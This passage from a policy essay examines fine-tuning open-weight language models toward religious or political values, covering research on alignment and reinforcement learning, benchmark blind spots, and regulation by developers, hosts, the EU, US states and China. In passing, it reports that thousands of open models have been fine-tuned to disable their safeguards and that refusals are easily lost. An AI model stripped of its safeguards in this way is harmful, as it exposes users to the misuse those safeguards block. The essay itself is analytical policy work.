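Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer the strongest support for the hypothesis, after making it more precise. They ask how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

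C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or an adapter. Without a program, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Most of this ability came from pretraining. The best score for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 67.6% with its pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones.

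These results partly reconcile the two sides, because a few hundred bytes can be enough for a good score, while the last few points may take far more. The smallest model needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. The method can't prove that no shorter program exists, and it doesn't count the data and computing needed to find the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, but not values.

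The hypothesis may fit some behaviours better than others. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from retraining its output layer alone. By that measure, much of what post-training adds in safety and politeness is superficial, but retraining the output layer leaves a clear gap in mathematics. That would help explain why refusals are so easy to lose. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that the choice of the output layer is arbitrary and that retraining it is an inefficient way to adapt a model.

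### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree most about reinforcement learning, which has greatly improved models' mathematics. One way to look for a hidden ability is to let the base model try many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 problems that a small Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

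Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried a different approach with another Qwen model. Reinforcement learning had raised its score on competition problems from 10% to 19%. They let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35%. But each substituted token influences the text that follows, and the base model couldn't have made those choices without the trained one.

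The best evidence that training does more than make existing successes more frequent comes from *KARL* (2026), which describes models trained to answer questions that require searching for information. The best of two attempts by a trained model scored higher than the best of sixteen by the original model, although sixteen attempts is far fewer than 64. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can combine steps a model already knows into solutions it has never produced. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), which sets out the opposing view, warns that success over many attempts is an imperfect measure of what a base model can do.

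None of this shows how much ability value training can destroy, since fine-tuning may remove abilities even when it adds none. For example, the model that Graham and colleagues trained on pseudoscience got worse at mathematics. Testing it many times on each problem would have helped to show whether it had lost the ability or just used it less often.

### The argument that intelligence tends towards the good

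Some philosophers reject the idea that intelligence can serve any goal equally well. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) contrasts Bostrom, who accepts this idea, with Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hope that the ability to reason may itself lead to moral insight.

This argument has an older Christian version. Redding, the head of the Christian Transhumanist Association, says in his talk *Playing God* that the Catholic and Orthodox traditions reject the orthogonality thesis. He quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart, who holds that the better a rational will understands the good, the more strongly it longs for it. Redding answers the obvious counterexample, a brilliant devil, by saying that Satan isn't a superintelligence. Dante shows him stuck in ice that his own beating wings keep frozen, which makes him more like an animal caught in a loop than a schemer.

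This view suggests that fine-tuning a model on cruelty or falsehood should make it less intelligent, and that more capable models should resist such training. The pseudoscience model fits the first prediction. The model trained on right-coded music doesn't, because it became extreme without getting worse at mathematics. A defender of Redding could fairly reply that school mathematics isn't what Hart means by intelligence, which includes knowing what is good. But this reply removes most of the conflict with Bostrom, who was writing only about skill in achieving goals.

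*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects on secular grounds that animals evolved to learn what they needed to survive, so their intelligence has values built into it. Language models learn from human writing, so their abilities probably carry traces of human values. But further training might still be able to replace those values with others, including bad ones.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers a position between the extremes, in which an AI that revises its own goals might end up at one of a limited number of stable ones. A fine-tuned model doesn't revise its goals, so the closest test would be to fine-tune copies of a model toward many different values, train them all further on the same neutral text and see whether their values converge.

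### Could religious training make a model better?

Bill Drexel's *Build an Angel, Not a Demigod* makes the more practical argument that AI companies should give their models something like a religious formation. A doctrine of original sin, for example, could teach a model to distrust its own apparently good intentions, and the Hindu idea of dharma, or rightful duty, could restrain it from seeking power. Drexel points out that religious commitment does better than secular programmes at reducing reoffending and addiction, while professional ethicists behave no better than their colleagues.

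This argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since a clever model would hardly need religious training if intelligence led to goodness by itself. If Drexel is right, a religiously trained model should act better than one given equally careful secular training, but nobody has shown this. Hwang's experiments with Christian feedback had no secular comparison, and in Zhang's experiment the creed of an invented religion worked less well than the same rules stated directly.

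The evidence about people may not transfer to models either. A religious person usually has a congregation, regular practices and others who notice when they fall short, whereas a fine-tuned model has only its training text. Drexel's example of the ethicists could weaken his argument, because training on theology may be more like studying ethics than joining a church.

### What benchmarks can miss

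The evidence that value training leaves abilities intact comes mostly from public benchmarks. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, found no decline on MMLU, on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, or on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. Mathematics and science questions have answers that don't depend on politics, so they are easy to mark but poor at detecting ideological damage. Judgement about medicine, history or law also depends on which sources a model treats as reliable and which causes it treats as likely.

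MMLU includes questions on all three of these fields, but a 20-point drop in three of its 57 subjects would lower the average across subjects by only about one point. A model could also pick the textbook answer to a multiple-choice question about a vaccine and still advise a parent against the vaccine.

Graham and colleagues found a shift of this kind even after training GPT-4.1 on accurate food advice written in a wellness tone. The model's credulity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.48 on health and 0.38 on history and archaeology.

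Assigning a model a persona in its prompt can also affect its capabilities. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of political personas in Spain, cites work by Dash and others in which models given political personas judged evidence by how well it fitted their assigned politics. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* cites earlier studies in which personas reduced factual accuracy and affected reasoning. Fine-tuning may have similar effects.

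Changing a model's values does sometimes lower its scores on general benchmarks. In Dang and colleagues' strongest set-up, Gemma's score on a multilingual version of MMLU fell from 60.8% to 53.0%, while Llama's fell by less than two points. Even without steering, a detailed prompt describing someone from the target country had already lowered Gemma's score to 56.2%.

It is unclear whether the losses fall mainly on subjects close to the new values. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used four methods to steer an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model towards 12 Chinese social values, such as patriotism and harmony, and reported MMLU scores by field. One method lowered the model's score by 6.8 points in the humanities and 5.0 in science and mathematics, while another lowered them by 1.5 and 5.4. Two methods did more harm to the humanities and two to science, so the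 results don't clearly support the researchers' suggestion that the humanities suffered most because those questions are closer to social values.

A better test would use factual questions that a model's new ideology might lead it to answer wrongly, and would score the answers against evidence. It would have to distinguish factual errors from differences in values. A Catholic model whose answers oppose abortion has different values from its starting model, but one whose answers include the claim that abortion causes breast cancer, which large studies don't support, has become less accurate. In law, the test could include questions about how a court is likely to rule, which a model can answer correctly even if its values favor a different ruling.

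## Who can limit value customisation

Four parties could set limits on a model such as Enoch or OpenScriptura's: the developer of the original model, the site that hosts the files, whoever offers the finished model to users, and the state. All of them have less control once the weights are public, and the original developer loses the most.

### The original developer

A developer can set conditions through a licence or an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, but most don't. In the survey by Chae and colleagues, 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and redistribute a model for nearly any purpose. Only 21.2% cited a use policy.

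Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the Qwen model cards don't mention it, and most Qwen models are released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad grant of rights legally rules out such restrictions. Meta's position is stronger because the Llama licence includes its use policy. That policy forbids harassment, disinformation and unlicensed medical practice, among other things, but doesn't forbid fine-tuning a model to the values of a religion or political party.

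Even a clear ban would be hard to enforce. Developers can rarely see how people use their copies of a model. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have seen the terms. Conventional open-source licences also rely on copyright, which requires a human author and so may not protect weights that a computer calculated.

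The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the spread of open weights as quick and irreversible, and notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the correction only works if the people who built on the old version choose to adopt it.

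The developer has more influence before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists building models that resist harmful fine-tuning as a research goal. One promising method is to filter dangerous topics out of the pretraining data, though *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes safeguards for open models as immature overall. Filtering suits weapons better than values, because a model can do without detailed knowledge of nerve agents, but one trained on no text about religion or politics would be useless for many ordinary purposes. A model that could not be fine-tuned to express new opinions would probably also be hard to fine-tune for anything else.

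### The host

Hugging Face can remove a model from the site where most people would look for it. Its current content policy dates from April 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which tracks changes to company terms. The sanctions include removing content, disabling access to it and suspending accounts. ConductAtlas also lists a milder sanction, "unranking", which presumably makes a model less visible.

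Hugging Face's restricted categories, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, include hate speech, harassment, terrorist content and anything that "harms individuals or groups". These rules would clearly cover GPT-4chan, which Hugging Face disabled in 2022 before it had such a detailed policy. They don't single out political or religious slant. Dangerous medical advice could count as harm to individuals, depending on interpretation. Another quoted clause gives the company wide discretion by letting it moderate other types of content as machine learning develops.

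In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, Hugging Face bases its policy on users' consent to what they see and to how others represent them. This principle works well for deepfakes but gives less guidance about a Calvinist chatbot, which misrepresents nobody and is downloaded on purpose. The same principle would support a rule against hidden slant, since users can't consent to a slant they don't know about.

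Enforcement depends partly on complaints. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a model has to give a reason, and the report opens a public discussion. One such report apparently called R1 1776 anti-China propaganda. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site had removed several models that made Xi sing but still hosted similar ones of Joe Biden. In one case, a co-founder objected to models made for "political purposes", citing the terms of the underlying software. If Hugging Face applied that standard to language models, it would have to remove most of the political models in the research literature.

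A removed model can also reappear elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that when another site, Civitai, banned models that imitated real people, its users downloaded them and organised a mass transfer to Hugging Face. Pressure on hosts has mostly concerned nonconsensual images of real people. In July 2026 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee sent Hugging Face a letter asking about tools that undress women in photographs, not about the opinions of its chatbots.

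### The deployer

The deployer is whoever runs the model for other people, such as a church with a chatbot on its website. It has the most practical control, since it can add a system prompt, filter answers, read complaints and switch the service off. Perplexity could fix its own paid service, but not the compressed copies on other people's computers. A seller of phones with Enoch installed loses this control over each phone it sells.

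Liability law gives deployers a reason to be careful. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends product liability as a remedy when someone removes a model's safeguards. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025) that anyone who substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer. A person who fell ill after following a chatbot's advice might then have a claim against the company that retrained it.

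The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but gives no remedy to someone who was merely misled about theology or tax. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer project such as OpenScriptura would probably be exempt, but a company selling Enoch phones in Europe would not.

### The EU's one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model. Someone who fine-tunes that model could in principle become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say this happens when the modification significantly changes the model, and suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used for the original training. The Commission's *General FAQ* still gives this figure in 2026, and says that modifiers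 become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer guidance on fine-tuned models but reports no change to the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A standard estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights. Alibaba reports that it pretrained the Qwen3 family, which includes OpenScriptura's starting model, on 36 trillion tokens. OpenScriptura's 3,024 examples would come to about 4.5 million tokens if each had 500 tokens and the training went over them three times.

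| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pretraining | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| The EU threshold for modifying it | 12 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 33% |
| Fine-tuning on 4.5 million tokens | 4.5 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | About one eight-millionth |
| Fanar-27B, continued pretraining | 166 billion | 2.7 × 10²² | 1.2% of Gemma-3-27B's |

OpenScriptura would have had to train on more than two million times as much text to cross the threshold. That would cost about $1.3 million at the price of Olmo 3's pretraining, instead of $11 to $16. Even Fanar is far below the one-third threshold, because Google trained its base model, Gemma-3-27B, on 14 trillion tokens.

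If a modifier can't find or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set the threshold for ordinary models at a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². Fanar's continued pretraining would also fall just below that threshold.

Even crossing the threshold wouldn't restrict a model's values. The provider of an ordinary open-source model mainly has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and a modifier's duties cover only the modification. Providers must assess and reduce serious risks only if their model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Qwen3-8B took about a sixth of that.

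The Commission chose a high threshold to spare small developers the cost of compliance. Hacker and Holweg accept that aim but say it is technically wrong to assume that a little fine-tuning changes a model only a little. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on 4chan posts. If the Act's duties fell only on original developers, nobody would have to test the resulting hate bot. *The Open-Weight Paradox* likewise warns that removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing that it falls below any sensible threshold. Graham and colleagues' results from 200 economics answers support both claims.

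Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a short structured check for new risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass, while training on hate speech would make the modifier a provider whatever its size. This is a sensible improvement, but it depends on the modifier's judgement. Mike Adams believes his health documents are true, so he would probably find no risk in them.

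The test also misses changes that need no training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds impose no duties based on the computing a model uses when it answers. An operator can therefore change a chatbot's politics with a system prompt, as xAI apparently did with Grok, without adding to the computing that counts towards a threshold.

The AI Act bans some practices regardless of compute. The list in the European Commission's *AI Act* includes harmful manipulation and, from December 2026, systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. It does not include having a political or religious viewpoint. A chatbot that covertly manipulated people might break the ban on harmful manipulation, but only if it also caused or threatened significant harm. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had full enforcement powers over providers with duties under the Act. *The EU can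 now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### Why American state laws miss small fine-tuners

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and also targets models at the 10²⁶ scale. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

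Training Qwen3-8B took less than 2% of the compute threshold in California's SB 53. Training DeepSeek-R1 probably took about 3%, counting only the parameters it activates for each token. A church that fine-tuned a much larger model would still be exempt, because the threshold applies to the computing that the developer itself used. A rich company such as Microsoft wouldn't become a frontier developer under the law by retraining R1 either, though its other models may make it one.

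These laws address catastrophic risks. SB 53 covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that persuades a few people to stop taking insulin causes harm far below that scale. Lowering the compute threshold alone would therefore apply the laws to many small developers without addressing the harms their models are most likely to cause.

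### What China and the US government demand

Some state rules do address a model's values directly.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Executive order of July 2025 |
| Who must comply | Anyone offering such a service to the public in mainland China | Companies selling language models to federal agencies |
| Values required | "Core socialist values" | Truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality" |
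| Main check | Security assessment and registration of services that can influence public opinion | Contract terms and documents from the seller |
| Main sanction | Penalties and suspension of the service | Loss of the contract, plus the cost of removing the model |

The Chinese rule applies to public-facing services regardless of training compute, so it covers small fine-tuners that the EU guideline misses. A 2024 technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions it should refuse and at most 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a chatbot can't comply by refusing to discuss those subjects. Huawei and Zhejiang University built DeepSeek-R1-Safe for this market. The rule doesn't cover models not offered to the Chinese public, which is why DeepSeek could release weights that Perplexity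 then retrained.

The American order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, limits only what the government buys. Under it, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A federal agency could presumably still buy a Catholic model for its chaplains if the model's outlook were plain. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to ask sellers for a use policy, a model card and a way for users to report bad answers. It also suggested asking for more detail about training and changes made by third parties, which could matter for fine-tuned models.

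The order's idea of neutrality is disputed. The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its main example of an ideological dogma and names no conservative equivalent. There is no accepted test of a neutral model. Rozado's phrase counts and questionnaires give conflicting results even for base models, so a seller could pass or fail depending on which measure an agency chose. Still, the American rule has a much narrower reach than the Chinese one. A company that won't follow it can sell to anyone except government agencies, whereas companies must follow the Chinese rule to lawfully serve the public in China.

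American politicians have also begun to object to models because of where they come from. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. These restrictions would not affect a church that fine-tunes Qwen, but officials would have to decide whether Perplexity's R1 1776 is still a Chinese model. The refusals that returned in its compressed copy are a reason to count it as one.

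### The case for free customisation

The main argument for leaving people free to customise models is that a ban would keep the original developers' choices in place for everyone. A few companies train the models that most people use, and those models already favour some views over others, as the AllFaith conversion test showed. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues that openness decentralises power, so that many people can work on AI that "reflects their needs and values".

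Religious liberty is another reason against requiring official approval. Most democracies let a church write its own catechism and train its own teachers, and a model that answers from the catechism looks like an extension of both. An official who had to approve the model would have to judge doctrine, for example by deciding whether the model discouraged people too strongly from leaving the faith.

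One reply is that this freedom belongs to the people who make models and may not extend to those who use them. Fanar-Sadiq's inheritance calculator divides a Shia family's estate by Sunni rules, which the family did not choose. States and large organisations can also use open weights to impose values. A country with many models is better off than one where the state or a single church provides the only good model in the local language. But this is a reason to keep alternatives available, which open weights make easier.

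### The case for common limits

Supporters of limits point first to the risk of hateful models. A maker can produce one without intending to, as the experiment with a country music fan's tastes showed. The people such a model insults did not choose it and gain nothing from its maker's freedom to customise it.

Harmful content is difficult to define. A broad definition could cover passages of scripture or ordinary religious teaching on sexuality, and those who write the rules tend to include their own norms, as QCRI did in FanarGuard's harmlessness score. Chae and colleagues cite a test from Kevin Klyman's work on use policies, under which restrictions on conduct are justified only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on incitement to violence easily passes this test, but a ban on "harmful views about gender" probably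 doesn't.

Medical harm is easier to agree on, since a person who stops taking insulin may die whatever their worldview. A chatbot that answers someone's questions about their own illness is closer to a consultation than to a book. It would therefore be reasonable to hold a company that offers one to a higher standard than a publisher, even though books and websites can legally make the same false claims in many countries. This standard would not require controlling what the model says about drug companies in general.

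Hidden slant is a different kind of problem, because the same model might be unobjectionable if users knew about its slant. Someone who chooses a model called RightWingGPT knows roughly what they are getting, unlike someone who asks a general assistant about Taiwan and gets Beijing's position as plain fact. Makers can disclose the views they deliberately train a model to express, but a duty to disclose all slant would be impossible to meet because every model has some.

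None of these limits would stop a determined person from customising a downloaded model, but they could reduce how many people come across the customised version, which matters for harms that grow with audience size.

### Middle proposals

One compromise is for every maker to keep the same refusals on matters such as weapons and child abuse, and choose its own positions on everything else. The research on refusals suggests that this is often feasible, and that about 100 good examples would be a useful start. A host or charity could publish these examples in several languages for communities to add to their own training data.

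But anyone with the weights can train the shared core away, so it would help makers who want a safe model but do little to restrain the rest. Values and safety also overlap on questions such as suicide, abortion and how to discipline a child. The core would have to leave many of these out or take positions that some communities reject.

Labels would leave the choice to users. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that states which models and data a model came from, what shaped its behaviour, and how it responds to realistic misuse. The card could also include a section on values, listing the positions the maker intended to teach and the measured changes on other subjects. The measurements are needed because training can teach a model things its maker didn't intend, as OpenScriptura's conversion scores suggest.

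Makers would fill in these labels themselves, so they could leave out bad results or choose flattering tests. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by the host. Labels also get lost or altered when people copy models, as with the repost of Enoch. Chae and colleagues recommend further work on signed, machine-readable records that would stay with a model through each round of fine-tuning.

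A third proposal is to require safety tests after fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg want the original developer to test the original model in general conditions and the modifier to test the modified model in its intended setting, with simpler procedures for small firms. Comparing the results would help show who was responsible for a fault. The basic test requires few resources, but a counselling chatbot would need a longer one that includes conversations with users in distress.

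A testing requirement would work better if it depended on how people use a model rather than on training compute. A student's experiment could be exempt, while a chatbot that gives the public medical or pastoral advice would need testing even if its training cost $15. The test should score refusals of criminal requests separately from political or religious answers, because a combined score like Huawei's would let a regulator demand ideological conformity in the name of safety.

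Hugging Face could introduce much of this without a law, by asking for test results before it recommends a model or lets it rank highly. It already has the milder sanction needed. A maker who refused could move to another site, as Civitai's users did, but would probably reach fewer people there.
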